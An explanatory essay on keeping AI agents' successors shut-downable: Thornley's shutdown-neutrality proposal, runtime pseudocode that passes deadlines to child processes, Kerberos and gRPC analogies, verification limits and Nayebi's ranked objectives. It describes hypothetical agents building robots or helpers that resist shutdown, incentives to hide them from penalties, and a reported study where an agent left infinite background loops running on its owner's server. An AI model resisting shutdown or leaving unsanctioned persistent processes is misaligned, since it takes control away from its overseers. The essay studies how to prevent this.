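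A designer might try to fix this by measuring length to the moment when the last descendant stops. An illustrative example shows what this would and wouldn't achieve. Suppose the agent cares about money at any date, and its helper will earn 500 points after midnight if it is still running:

| | All descendants stop by midnight | Some run on |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the limit | 98 points (99% likely) | 598 points (1% likely) |
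| Leaves it out | 100 points (1% likely) | 600 points (99% likely) |

An agent that maximises its expected total gets 103 points with the limit and 595 without, so it would include the limit only for a reward of more than 492 points. A neutral agent sees a difference of only 2 points in each column. It still leaves out the limit, but any reward above 2 points would change its choice. With this definition of length, neutrality would make an agent with long-term goals as easy to persuade as one with a short horizon, but the agent would still need some reward to comply.

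An agent that is neutral about how long its helper runs has no preference for meeting a deadline. If a helper that stopped at midnight and one that ran for ten years were equally good in every other way, the agent would choose between them at random. It wouldn't give up anything to make a helper last longer or stop sooner.

The wider definition also weakens the guarantee that Thornley wanted. Suppose the agent starts a simple clock program that will run until midnight whatever happens. If no other descendant runs later, every trajectory now has the same length, whether the firm shuts the agent down at noon or at eleven at night. The agent may therefore prefer the later shutdown and resist the earlier one. To prevent this, the designer would have to allow preferences only between trajectories that match in both the agent's own shutdown time and its last descendant's. Thornley notes that conditions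 like POST could apply to any set of contexts where an agent should have preferences within each context but not between them, so a double condition fits his approach, though somebody would still have to determine when the last descendant had stopped.

Neutrality helps more where successors have time limits by default. Thornley expects resisting shutdown to use up time, energy or computing power in almost every case, and a neutral agent won't use these just to change how long it runs. With the double condition, it wouldn't use them to remove a helper's end date either. The agent might still remove the date for another reason, such as the extra 5 points from customers who want a lasting helper.

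A neutral agent can also defeat a safeguard by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its own shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Writing a script that loops forever because it is shorter would be a similar accident. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. The firm could put the same end date on a helper's program, its server and its access to the bank account.

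Thornley focuses on whether agents let people shut them down, and he doesn't claim that his proposal solves the problem of successors. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he expects that designers would need to train an agent to have a separate goal of creating only corrigible subagents. He accepts that this training might fail because designers might reward the wrong behaviour, the agent might learn a different goal from the one they rewarded, or it might only pretend to have learned the goal.

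He does think neutrality would make such training easier, and gives the example of an agent meant to repair its own shutdown button. The repair requires connecting ten wires, but training has left the agent satisfied with nine. An agent that wants as much money as possible has a strong reason to stop at nine, because a working button could end its earnings, while a neutral agent has no such reason. Similarly, an agent trained to give its helpers end dates might learn to write unenforced ones if it profited from lasting helpers. It would have less reason to do so if it were neutral about how long they lasted.

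### Secrecy, penalties and investment

Even if a neutral agent builds a troublesome successor, Thornley expects people to notice. One of his examples is a money-making agent waiting for a coin toss. If the coin lands one way, the agent will earn nothing at step three and shut down at step four. If it lands the other way, people will probably shut the agent down at step three, but it would earn $3 at that step if they didn't. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf in the second case, which raises the chance of earning the $3 from 10% to 40%.

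A neutral agent would build this robot if it were free. Given shutdown at step three, the agent makes $2 with or without the robot. Given shutdown at step four, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot raises the share of profitable outcomes among those where shutdown comes at step four. The robot would resist shutdown in a situation where its creator, deciding after the toss, would not.

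Thornley thinks cost will usually prevent this. If building the robot costs $1 at the first step, the agent decides against it, at least under Neutrality+, a stronger condition he uses to settle cases where neither option is better for every length. Under this condition, the agent adds up the expected utilities for the different lengths and ignores how likely each length is. The sum is $2 + 2.5 = 4.5$ without the robot and $1 + 2.33 = 3.33$ with it. On these figures, the robot is worth building only if it costs less than about 42 cents.

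Thornley also considers two ways of building the robot. A secret robot costs $1 and carries a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, while an obvious one costs 50 cents and carries a 99% chance. The neutral agent builds the obvious one because it saves 50 cents and the agent doesn't mind the near-certain shutdown. Thornley gives the same reply about subagents in general. Neutral agents might create subagents that resist shutdown, but they wouldn't give up anything to do so covertly, so people would probably be able to notice and intervene.

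This reply is persuasive where secrecy costs extra, but a successor can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it. A script on a rented server may be both the cheapest option and the one the firm is least likely to check. Thornley accepts that the cheapest way to build the robot may sometimes happen to be secret.

Penalties also affect whether a neutral agent complies. If the firm's only response to an unlimited helper is to shut the agent down, the agent has no reason to hide the helper, but the threat doesn't deter it from building one either. In another of Thornley's examples, a neutral agent steals $2 instead of earning $1 honestly, although the theft will almost certainly lead to early shutdown. A fine can deter the theft because it lowers the agent's score however long the agent lives, but for the same reason the agent will pay for a disguise that makes the fine less likely. Thornley suggests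 that people could pledge to stop trading with agents they catch resisting shutdown. Such a pledge would penalize resistance, but would also give a neutral agent a reason to avoid being caught.

Neutral agents can invest, despite the common objection to the proposal that they never would because they won't give anything up for a longer life. In Thornley's example, one option earns $1 now and nothing later, and the other earns nothing now and $3 at the next step, if the agent is still running. The first option is better if the agent is shut down early, and the second is better if it is shut down late, so Neutrality doesn't decide between them. Neutrality+ makes the agent invest, because the investment's earnings in the two cases sum to $0 + 3 = 3$, while the quick option's sum to $1 + 1 = 2$. A neutral agent will build a useful helper for the same reason, since the helper is also an investment.

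Designers can also choose how much weight the agent gives each possible lifespan, which makes it act as though it faced whatever fixed probabilities of shutdown they want. If lifespans ending at midnight had almost all the weight, the agent would seldom invest in the following day. Holtman's agent can't take account of its shutdown in this way. In one simulation, it interrupted production to improve its petrol-car line in the last step before its stop button was pressed, and never used the improvement. A creator that planned like this would build helpers for a future after its own shutdown.

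### Training for neutrality

Thornley proposes a training method that rewards an agent for varying when it shuts down. The agent goes through a series of, say, ten episodes in the same environment, and in each one it can bring its shutdown forward or delay it. The trainers erase its memory after each episode. They multiply the reward it earns for the task by $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 and $n$ is how many times it has already chosen that episode length in the series.

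For example, suppose there are two possible lengths, the task is worth 1 point each time and $\lambda$ is 0.9. Over ten episodes, an agent that always chooses the same length gets about 6.5 points, while one that chooses between the lengths with equal probability averages about 8.0. Strict alternation would earn about 8.2, but the agent can't alternate if it can't remember its last choice. Training therefore favours choosing randomly between lengths, as POST requires, and the agent still does best by performing the task well within each length.

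The method trains an agent's choices about its own shutdown. Thornley reports that he and his co-authors had tested it by 2025 on some simple reinforcement-learning agents, and that it worked well there. For his argument about new agents, he cites no experiment in which a neutral agent could build a successor.

A further stage of the proposed training could even discourage time limits. To teach Timestep Dominance, Thornley would offer the agent choices such as spending ten seconds to make early shutdown less likely, or using computing power to make it more likely, and give it less reward whenever it accepts. If trainers extended this scheme to successors' lifetimes, the agent would also get less reward for spending ten seconds to give a successor an end date.

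## Setting and enforcing inherited deadlines in software agents

A firm that runs an agent on its own machines can limit the agent's successors without relying on the agent's objective or training. To start a program, the agent must send a request to other software, called a runtime, which loads the program and gives it memory and processor time. If the runtime gives every program the agent starts a deadline no later than the agent's own, and kills the program at that time, the inheritance rule holds even if the agent would have left the limit out.

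### How a runtime passes a deadline down

The runtime records the creator and deadline of every process it starts. When an agent asks to start a successor, it may request an end time. The successor's deadline is either that time or the agent's own deadline, whichever is earlier. If the agent requests no end time, the successor gets the agent's deadline.

```
start(creator, program, requested_end = infinity):
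    if creator.closed or now() >= creator.deadline:
        refuse
    child = new record
    child.creator  = creator
    child.deadline = min(requested_end, creator.deadline)
    child.closed   = false
    run program as child

stop(agent):
    agent.closed = true
    for each child whose creator is agent:
        stop(child)
    kill agent's process

every second, for each agent that is not closed:
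    if now() >= agent.deadline or agent's process has ended:
        stop(agent)
```

In `stop`, the runtime closes the agent to new requests before listing its children, because the agent could otherwise start another child after the runtime had made the list. For the same reason, the runtime must perform the check at the top of `start` and create the new record as a single step that no call to `stop` can interrupt.

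Here is one day in the life of the bank-balance agent under this runtime, with three generations of processes:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The firm starts the agent with a deadline of midnight | The agent may run until midnight |
| 13:00 | The agent starts a market watcher and requests 20:00 | The watcher gets 20:00, which is earlier than midnight |
| 14:00 | The watcher starts a news reader and requests 06:00 the next day | The reader gets 20:00, its creator's deadline |
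| 16:00 | The firm moves the agent's deadline to 19:00 | All three processes will stop by about 19:00 |
| 18:00 | The watcher crashes | The runtime stops the reader about a second later |
| 19:00 | The agent reaches its deadline | The runtime stops the agent |

At 14:00 the runtime didn't have to look up the first agent's deadline, because the watcher's deadline was already no later than that. Each new process needs only one comparison, however long the line of descent.

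The change at 16:00 also needed no special code. The watcher's and reader's records still listed 20:00, but stopping the first agent at 19:00 would have stopped them too. If the firm had instead extended the first agent's deadline to the following noon, the other two would still have stopped at 20:00. Both results match the safer arrangement for renewals described earlier.

Stopping the reader at 18:00 is stricter than the inheritance rule, which would have let it run until 19:00. The reason to stop it early is that nobody was left to use its results, but this approach also means that an accidental crash destroys the unfinished work of every descendant. To avoid that loss, a designer could transfer the reader to the first agent and leave its deadline unchanged.

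### Tickets that expire with their source

Network engineers were using the same minimum long before the current generation of AI agents. Kerberos is a protocol that lets people and programs prove their identity to the servers on a network. A user who logs in receives a master ticket (formally a "ticket-granting ticket") and exchanges it for further tickets to particular services, such as a file server. Neuman et al. (2005), in *The Kerberos Network Authentication Service (V5)*, specify that if the user requests an end time, the new ticket expires at

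$$E_{\text{new}} = \min\big(E_{\text{request}},\; E_{\text{master}},\; S_{\text{master}} + \min(L_{\text{service}}, L_{\text{network}})\big) .$$

Here $E$ is an end time, $S_{\text{master}}$ is when the master ticket became valid, and $L_{\text{service}}$ and $L_{\text{network}}$ are the longest lifetimes that the service and the network allow. If the user doesn't request an end time, the ticket server copies the master ticket's.

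Suppose a user logs in at 09:00 and gets a master ticket that expires at 19:00. The file server allows lifetimes of up to nine hours, and the network allows up to ten. At 17:00 the user asks for a file-server ticket that lasts until midnight. The new ticket expires at 18:00, nine hours after the login, because that is earlier than both midnight and 19:00.

Real servers have not always counted from the same moment. Cox (2002), in *Ticket lifetimes > 10 hrs?*, pointed out that one Kerberos server's code measured the service's maximum from the time of the request. Counted that way, the nine hours would run from 17:00 until 02:00, and the ticket would expire with the master ticket at 19:00. The two methods give expiry times an hour apart, but neither lets the new ticket outlast its source, because both include $E_{\text{master}}$ in the minimum. An agent runtime benefits from the same redundancy,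 because the creator's deadline still applies if a programmer miscalculates one of the other limits.

Users can't get around the cap by requesting a postdated ticket, which becomes valid later. Neuman et al. allow such tickets, but their start, end and any renewals must fall within the period for which the master ticket could be renewed.

Kerberos also shows how a deadline can end access that an off-switch misses. If someone steals a master ticket and the owner reports the theft, the ticket server adds it to a list of cancelled tickets and stops issuing tickets based on it. But ordinary tickets the thief has already obtained keep working until they expire, because services accept them without contacting the ticket server. In the example, if the theft were reported at 17:30, the thief would still have access to the file server until 18:00. Expiry ends access without anyone having to notify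 the services, but only at a time chosen in advance.

A ticket only grants permission, though, so its expiry doesn't stop any program. A process that no longer needs the file server can keep running after 18:00.

### Cancelling work on other machines

A program can also pass on a deadline when it requests work from another program. gRPC is a system that lets a program on one machine call a function on another. gRPC's *Deadlines* gives the example of a client that requests a profile from a user server at 13:00:00 and will wait two seconds. The user server spends half a second on the request and then needs a list of transactions from a billing server, so it passes on a time limit of 1.5 seconds. At 13:00:02 the client and the user server both stop waiting, and the billing server detects that the call is over and cleans up.

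gRPC sends the remaining time instead of the date because the two servers' clocks may disagree. This is the opposite of the choice recommended earlier for long lines of descent, where small delays in delivery add up. For a call that lasts two seconds and passes through two or three servers, a wrong clock is the bigger danger.

The protection deadlines offer depends heavily on defaults. A gRPC call has no deadline unless the programmer sets one, so a client can wait indefinitely. Some versions of gRPC, such as those for Java and Go, pass an existing deadline on to further calls automatically, while in C++ the programmer must switch this on. Microsoft's guide to gRPC warns that programmers who pass deadlines on by hand can easily miss a call, and describes an automatic setting for Microsoft's own version. With that setting, if the original call has ten seconds left and the next call has a five-second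 deadline, the five-second deadline applies.

When a deadline passes, gRPC cancels the call, but the billing server's own program is responsible for stopping any work it started to answer the call. gRPC advises programs with long-running work to check periodically whether the call has been cancelled. If a program never checks, its work continues after everyone has stopped waiting for the result. This arrangement, called cooperative cancellation, is adequate for a billing server whose developers want to save electricity. But the problem of willingness to stop returns when a successor does better by ignoring the cancellation, so the runtime in the pseudocode kills the process instead of asking it to stop.

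Java's designers have been working on a stricter arrangement for tasks inside a single program. In the older approach, described in JAVAPRO's *Structured Concurrency in Java 26 (JEP 525 Deep Dive)* (2026), a task may keep running after the operation that started it has returned. Tools that list a program's running tasks don't show which operation each task belongs to. *Structured Concurrency (Sixth Preview)* (Bateman, Klang and Pressler, 2025) defines structured concurrency as treating a group of related tasks as a single unit of work. The programmer opens a "scope", starts the subtasks inside it and waits for them there. The aims are to confine each subtask's lifetime to its parent's scope, cancel reliably and make the hierarchy of tasks visible (InfoQ, 2025).

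These are almost exactly what a runtime needs for an inheritance rule. The feature was still a preview in Java 26, and InfoQ (2026) reports a seventh preview for Java 27. The sixth preview let programmers specify what happens when a scope times out.

A system can keep a child from outliving its parent, however, either by stopping the child when the parent ends or by making the parent wait for the child to finish. In the second design, a child that ignores its cancellation keeps the parent running, and both miss the deadline. An inheritance rule therefore has to keep the parent's deadline fixed, and the system must be able to forcibly stop any descendants still running when it arrives.

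### Who may stop whom

A runtime that can kill processes needs a rule for which agents can request it. If any agent could stop any other, the bank-balance agent could switch off a program that the firm had set to monitor it. But an agent that couldn't stop anything would be unable to shut down the processes it had started.

Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, give a formal model of this authority. They represent a network of agents as a family tree with a main agent $a_0$ at its root, and assume that each subagent has exactly one parent. Write $E$ for the set of parent–child pairs and $\kappa(a)$ for the set of things agent $a$ has the capability to do. Their default rule is

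$$\text{Terminate}(a,b) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{kill} \in \kappa(a) \;\wedge\; \big((a,b) \in E \;\vee\; a = a_0\big).$$

Agent $a$ may terminate agent $b$ only if $a$ has the "kill" capability and is either $b$'s direct parent or the main agent. An agent may not stop its siblings or its own creator unless someone has explicitly authorised it to.

In the day described above, the watcher could stop the news reader, and the bank-balance agent could stop both. Suppose the reader had also started a program to archive headlines. Under the formula, the watcher could not stop the archiver, its grandchild, so shutting down its own branch would stop the reader but leave the archiver running. But Cai and colleagues' explanation of the formula lets a direct parent terminate any of its descendants, including the archiver. The difference matters in practice once there are four generations.

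A runtime can avoid the ambiguity by carrying out all of `stop` under its own authority. The watcher then needs permission only to trigger `stop`, and the runtime applies it to the descendants from the top down.

The rule also limits who may terminate an agent without requiring anyone to do so. The model records each subagent's lifespan as either "one-time", for a single or bounded task, or "persistent", for continuing responsibilities, and neither label has an end date. The model allows a one-time parent to have a persistent subagent. To turn the termination rule into an inheritance rule, a designer would replace the two labels with a deadline and require termination at that deadline.

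Assuming that each agent has a single parent is convenient because the hierarchy is then a tree, and every agent has exactly one creator's deadline to inherit. *OpenSage*'s shared pool of subagents, described earlier, doesn't fit this assumption, so its runtime would also have to record the caller of each job.

### What agent software does in practice

The agent_sdk library, a small library for the Rust programming language, contains several of these mechanisms. Its *subagent.rs* file, which starts subagents, gives each one a cancellation signal linked to its parent's, so cancelling the parent also cancels the subagent. A counter records how many generations deep a subagent is, and tools compare it with a maximum that the surrounding application sets. The library also passes down a shared limit on how many subagents may run at once.

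A programmer can optionally give a subagent a timeout in milliseconds. If it runs out, the library sends the cancellation signal and also aborts the task, because, according to a comment in the code, a detached task could otherwise keep making calls to outside services. The library doesn't calculate the timeout from the time the parent has left, so a parent with ten minutes remaining can start a subagent with a one-hour timeout. If something cancels the parent after ten minutes, the signal reaches the subagent and stops it too. Otherwise, the subagent can run for the full hour.

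The library also limits each subagent to 100 turns unless the programmer chooses another number. A turn is roughly one round of the model producing output and using tools. This limit doesn't pass down either, since every subagent gets a fresh allowance. If an agent with 100 turns started one subagent per turn, and each of those did the same, the first generation of subagents could use 10,000 turns and the second 1,000,000. The limits on depth and on simultaneous subagents restrain this growth.

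*EffGen*'s shared time allowances and Hermes's clean-up of child processes, both described earlier, provide other parts of the mechanism. None of these designs requires a calendar deadline for every descendant, but any of them could be extended to include one.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested agents that had broad access and no enforced end time. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, lasting memory and messaging services. The agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, with unrestricted command-line access. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

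In one case study, a researcher who was not the agent's owner tried several times to draw agents into endless activity. The researcher first asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and watch whether that file went out of date. Ash started two infinite loops as background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and said the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said they would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two loops running and offered to build a larger version.

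In another attempt, the researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to keep answering each other's messages. The agents did so for about an hour, then shut down the scheduled jobs that relayed the messages. Flux had also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues conclude that short conversational tasks had turned into permanent changes to the owner's server.

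These are concrete examples of the trading script's loop and the scheduled job described earlier, and neither required an agent that wanted anything to outlast it. The study can't show how often this happens, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for single examples of failure and hadn't followed OpenClaw's own security recommendations. They also found that agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to.

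The setup shows that a runtime has to be able to see every process and keep its records and clock outside the agent's control, for instance on the computer that hosts the agent's virtual machine. OpenClaw could in principle have recorded every subagent that Ash started through the framework, but Ash launched its loops from the command line. Only the operating system or the software running the virtual machine could see every process. Some of the agents also had administrator privileges, and all of them, including Ash, could edit any file in their workspaces, including their own operating instructions, so they could have rewritten a deadline stored there.

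Shutting down the whole virtual machine would have stopped both of Ash's loops without anyone having to find them. But a scheduled job saved on the machine's disk might start again when somebody restarted it, so the host should also refuse to restart an expired machine until a person has reviewed what is on it.

### Useful jobs that must outlast the task

Some jobs should keep running after the agent that wrote them has stopped. An engineer can take responsibility for such a job, which makes the engineer its creator under the broad definition discussed earlier, and must then choose a new deadline. Setting no deadline lets forgotten jobs accumulate, although it avoids having a payroll program fail on an arbitrary date.

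Renewable Kerberos tickets offer a compromise. Each has two end times, an ordinary one that comes soon and a final one, called "renew-till", after which nobody can renew it. As Microsoft's Kerberos documentation explains, the ticket server fixes the final time when it first issues the ticket, and the holder must ask for each renewal before the current period ends. A renewed ticket expires at

$$E_{\text{renewed}} = \min\big(\text{renew-till},\; S_{\text{renewed}} + (E_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{old}})\big),$$

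so each period is as long as the one before, unless the final time cuts it short.

Suppose the bank-balance agent writes a program that archives share prices, and on Monday at 09:00 an engineer approves it to run until Friday at 17:00, with its permission renewed every 24 hours. The runtime renews the permission each morning, and the last renewal, on Friday, lasts only eight hours. If the engineer withdraws approval on Wednesday at noon and the stop message never arrives, the program still stops by 09:00 on Thursday, when its permission expires. The inheritance rule applies the final deadline to anything the archiver starts, so a helper program may have its own renewals, but none can extend past Friday at 17:00.

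A program with a renewable time limit expires if it loses its connection, whereas one with an ordinary off-switch keeps running. The computer scientists Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey argued for the same default, which they called "death by default". Their approach, "apoptotic computing", is named after apoptosis, the programmed death of cells.

Short renewal periods limit how long an abandoned program can keep running, but they also make useful programs more fragile. If programs must renew every ten minutes, an eleven-minute network failure could stop every job in the firm, while weekly renewal could let a cancelled job run for almost seven more days. A designer could give the payroll program a long period and an experimental trading agent a short one. Either way, the host has to enforce the expiry, because the program's own code might not include a check for it.

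### Work beyond the runtime's reach

The runtime can kill only processes on machines it controls. When the bank-balance agent hands work to an outside service, such as a company that rents out servers, the runtime can stop the agent's side of the work and send a cancellation message, but the service decides whether to act on it. Kerberos has the same problem across organisations. A list of cancelled tickets has no effect on a master ticket for another organisation's network unless somebody sends the list there too.

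The need to pay for computing often sets a second limit on how long an agent runs, as Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in the podcast interview *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024). A subscription has to be renewed and can be traced to the person paying for it. But someone can also pay for ten years of computing in advance, as people do with domain names, and then forget about it. A firm can reduce this risk by having the runtime apply the same limit to purchases as to processes, so that an agent can't buy any service that extends past its own deadline.

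Some systems have no single company or operator that can switch them off. A blockchain is a shared record that thousands of independent computers keep and update, and it can hold programs that all of them run. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes AI agents built on blockchains that hold their own money and use it to pay for computing power. One project, Spore.fun, runs agents that breed successors. To halt a blockchain program called The DAO in 2016, people had to get a large part of the network to adopt a new version of the record, which other users opposed.

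Hu and Fangting note that such an agent only freezes when it runs out of money, and anyone can revive it decades later by sending it funds. Running out of money therefore doesn't give it a deadline. The remaining controls lie with outside services. Websites can stop listing the agent's products, companies that issue digital currencies can freeze its holdings, and data providers can refuse to serve it. These measures make the agent less effective but don't end it.

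Hu and Fangting's paper is a work of speculative design centred on a fictional technical standard dated 2035. The standard requires every agent it covers to have a human owner and a named heir, because the agents can't be terminated. A simpler option for a program that nobody can alter after deployment is to give it an end date, which nobody could then remove. For example, the program could refuse to spend money after midnight on a given day, and extending that deadline would be as hard as stopping a similar program without one. The date must be included before deployment, and the program can enforce it only on money and actions it controls.

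### Zittrain's time to live for agents

To work across firms, these limits would need a common standard, so that a server receiving a request from an unfamiliar agent could tell when the agent was supposed to stop. Zittrain proposed one in 2024 because he was worried about agents that keep running after the people who started them have forgotten about them.

Zittrain suggested that agents should stop after a certain number of steps and stay inactive until a person revives them. He based the idea on the "time to live" of data on the internet. Data travels in small packets that pass from one router to the next, and a mistake in the routers' settings could send a packet round in circles forever. Each packet therefore starts with a limited number of hops, and a router discards it when they run out. Under Zittrain's proposal, some kinds of agent could have more steps than others, and a label would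 show the number. Other parties would know to be suspicious of an agent labelled with a million steps.

The packet's limit works because routers enforce it. A packet cannot override the limit, and routers don't need to know where the packet came from. An agent's steps happen inside whatever computer runs it, so the equivalent enforcers would be the services it contacts. They could reject an agent that had used up its steps, but they would rely on someone else to count those steps honestly.

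A count of steps also isn't a deadline. An agent with three steps left could wait a year between them. And the proposal as Zittrain outlined it doesn't settle what a successor receives. If each successor starts with a full count, a chain of agents can go on forever, like the chain of 24-hour lifetimes earlier. If a successor inherits its creator's remaining count, the chain ends, but the total work can still grow quickly. Suppose an agent has ten steps left and creates a successor with each one, and both then continue with one step fewer. Together with all their descendants they take

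$$2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$$

steps. Dividing the remaining steps between creator and successor, instead of copying them, would keep the total at ten. A standard could combine a divided count with an inherited date, so that one limited the amount of activity and the other when it ended.

Zittrain also wanted agents to carry something like a vehicle's licence plate, which would let the authorities trace an agent to a responsible person without making that person's name public. To encourage labelling, he suggested capping the legal liability of those who use labels. Businesses could then be more suspicious of an unlabelled agent, for example if it tried to order a thousand pizzas.

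Later work on the surrounding infrastructure has focused mostly on identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes research on shared systems outside the agents, including ways to attribute actions to particular agents or users. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agent standards, and Shapira and colleagues list its priorities as identity, authorization and security.

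Zittrain helped organise two workshops at Harvard early that year. The first, described in Berkman Klein Center's *Towards an Internet Ecosystem for Sane Autonomous Agents* (2026), considered whether standards for identifying agents could come from industry, regulation or collaboration like that behind the internet's protocols. The second, described in Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026), still treated as open questions whether agents should have licence plates and how closely they should be tied to the people who create them. Neither workshop's published list of questions mentions a time to live. Identification would make one easier to introduce, because a service that can trace an agent to its creator can also check when that creator was due to stop.

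## Checking before it runs that a successor will respect the limit

A helper that will stop at midnight and one that will run for ten years can look the same a minute before midnight, since both are trading and neither has yet broken the inheritance rule. A violation shows only after midnight, when a penalty can no longer affect the bank-balance agent. A bad trade, by contrast, appears in the accounts while the agent can still lose points for it. A firm therefore has to predict a violation to act on it in time, preferably before the helper starts.

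The firm could get some of the evidence before putting the helper to work by running it on an isolated machine, setting the clock to five minutes to midnight and watching what it does. But this only shows how the helper responds to the prices and messages in the test.

### Three claims about a helper

The firm might want to establish any of three claims about a helper with a midnight deadline:

- It will have stopped by midnight.
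- Nothing it starts will still be running after midnight.
- It won't do anything before midnight for the sake of what happens afterwards.

The runtime's timer will stop any helper, so nobody has to read its code or work out whether it would otherwise loop forever.

The timer doesn't show that the helper will leave nothing running, because the runtime can't shut down a server the helper rents elsewhere. To rule out such a server in advance, a checker has to predict whether the helper will ever send the rental request, and that may depend on prices nobody knows yet. Cutting off the helper's network access would make this prediction unnecessary, but a trading helper needs that access to work.

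Motives are harder still to check. Suppose the helper buys a share at noon that will probably rise by tonight and rise further next year. The purchase serves both an objective that ends at midnight and one that ends in a year. To tell them apart, the checker has to predict what the helper would do if they conflicted, for instance if it could sell the share for 100 tonight or 150 next year. In a written successor, the checker may find a line that adds up rewards only until midnight, but another part of the program might still value shares by next year's profits. For a trained successor, the checker would have to rely on tests of its behaviour.

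### What the halting problem rules out

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose somebody claimed to have written such a checker, called `stops`. A programmer could then write this:

```
contrary():
    if stops(contrary):
        loop forever
    otherwise:
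        stop
```

`contrary` loops forever if the checker outputs that it stops, and stops if the checker outputs that it doesn't. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

A similar argument applies to what a helper leaves behind. For any program P, someone could write a helper that runs P and then rents a server for a year. This helper rents the server only if P stops, so a checker that could always tell whether a helper would ever rent a server could solve the halting problem.

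This result only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. It is still easy to prove that a program that counts to ten will stop. A checker can also reject whatever it can't analyse. For example, it could accept only programs whose loops run a set number of times, as Yudkowsky's list of principles required. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs but would never approve one that runs forever.

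The halting problem also concerns whether a program *ever* stops. A checker can always find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it on its inputs for that long. This takes about as long as running the helper, so a timer is much simpler if only the stopping time matters.

### Rules that have to judge new programs

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) extends the argument from stopping to following rules in general. Jilk describes an agent's life as a history of alternating actions and observations, and a set of rules as the histories that count as good. Verifying an agent means showing that, from any good history, it chooses an action that keeps the history good. Jilk argues that no automated procedure can do this for every agent, provided the rules forbid something and always leave at least one permitted action. He relies on Rice's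 theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

Developers could still prove by hand that a particular agent complies, which is easy for an agent that never acts. But they would need a new proof every time they changed the code, and a proof for an agent that learns would have to cover every possible sequence of observations.

Jilk therefore considers a separate program he calls a "deontological governor". It sits between the agent and the outside world and passes on a proposed action only if the rules permit it. Developers can verify the governor once, and it continues to work as the agent learns.

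The difficulty returns when the agent tries to create a successor, because the governor must determine whether the new program will always follow the rules, including the rules about the programs it creates in turn. Jilk argues that the set of good histories itself then becomes undecidable. This means that the governor has no computable rule to apply, in addition to the agent being hard to check.

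Jilk suggests that designers might avoid this by requiring every successor to use the same governor. Successors would then need the same inputs and outputs as their creator, with the same meanings. A governor built to evaluate share orders can't evaluate the movements of a robot arm or the sentences in a phone call, so the bank-balance agent could build only other traders. Jilk is also unsure whether a governor could identify which actions properly install a governor.

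A rule that covers only deadlines would reduce this burden. "No output after midnight" applies equally to share orders, motor commands and speech, so one simple governor could control very different successors. But a governor that also had to stop a successor from leaving something running would need to detect which outputs start new work. For example, an email to a freelancer might contain a market report or a request to keep trading until spring.

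Jilk's last objection concerns motives. He imagines a larger agent with a component that can output only "good" or "bad", which its developers have built to always output "good". They can easily prove that it does, but the rest of the agent determines what happens. A successor could likewise contain a planning module whose horizon provably ends at midnight, while other code turned its plans into ten-year contracts.

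### Five ranked objectives

Designers could prove that good behaviour is optimal for one kind of agent and then give everything it creates the same objectives, instead of analysing arbitrary successors. Nayebi takes this approach to corrigibility in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He argues that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment where the agent can shut itself down, rewrite its own reward or benefit from catastrophes. He therefore uses five separate objectives, ranked by weight.

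In the simplest version, an assistant and a person play one round of a game in which each sees only part of the situation. The assistant can propose an action and wait for approval, disable the off-switch and act, or shut itself off. It can also send the person a message. Its objectives are:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| $U_1$: deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself off |
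| $U_2$: switch access | 0 if the off-switch is as likely to work as if the assistant had done nothing, otherwise as low as −1 |
| $U_3$: truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells the person is true, otherwise −1 |
| $U_4$: low impact | 0 if a set of other measures stay as they would have been without it, otherwise as low as −1 |
| $U_5$: the task | Between $-B$ and $B$ |

The assistant maximises $\alpha_1U_1 + \cdots + \alpha_5U_5$, where the weights fall from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and are all positive. They must also satisfy

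$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5 ,$$

where $|c_{\min}|$ is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero.

For example, if $B$ and $|c_{\min}|$ are both 1, the weights could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An assistant that waits for approval but lies, has the greatest possible impact and ruins the task scores $7 - 4 - 3 - 1 = -1$. One that acts without approval but does everything else perfectly still scores lower, at $-7 + 4 + 1 = -2$.

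The single-round theorem is that every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. To prove this, Nayebi takes an assistant that sometimes acts without approval and replaces each of those actions with waiting. This always raises the expected score, so the original assistant wasn't optimal. He uses the same argument to rule out lies and avoidable impact.

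### Many rounds, and agents that start others

A one-round game can't include successors, so Nayebi extends the game to $T$ rounds and adds a "spawn" action that starts a sub-agent from given code, model weights or a prompt. The assistant counts as corrigible only if every sub-agent it starts also shuts down on request, doesn't interfere with the switch and starts only corrigible sub-agents.

He meets this condition by defining "spawn" so that every sub-agent inherits the five objectives. Inheritance is therefore an assumption, and the theorem doesn't show that an agent free to choose its successor's objectives would give it the same five.

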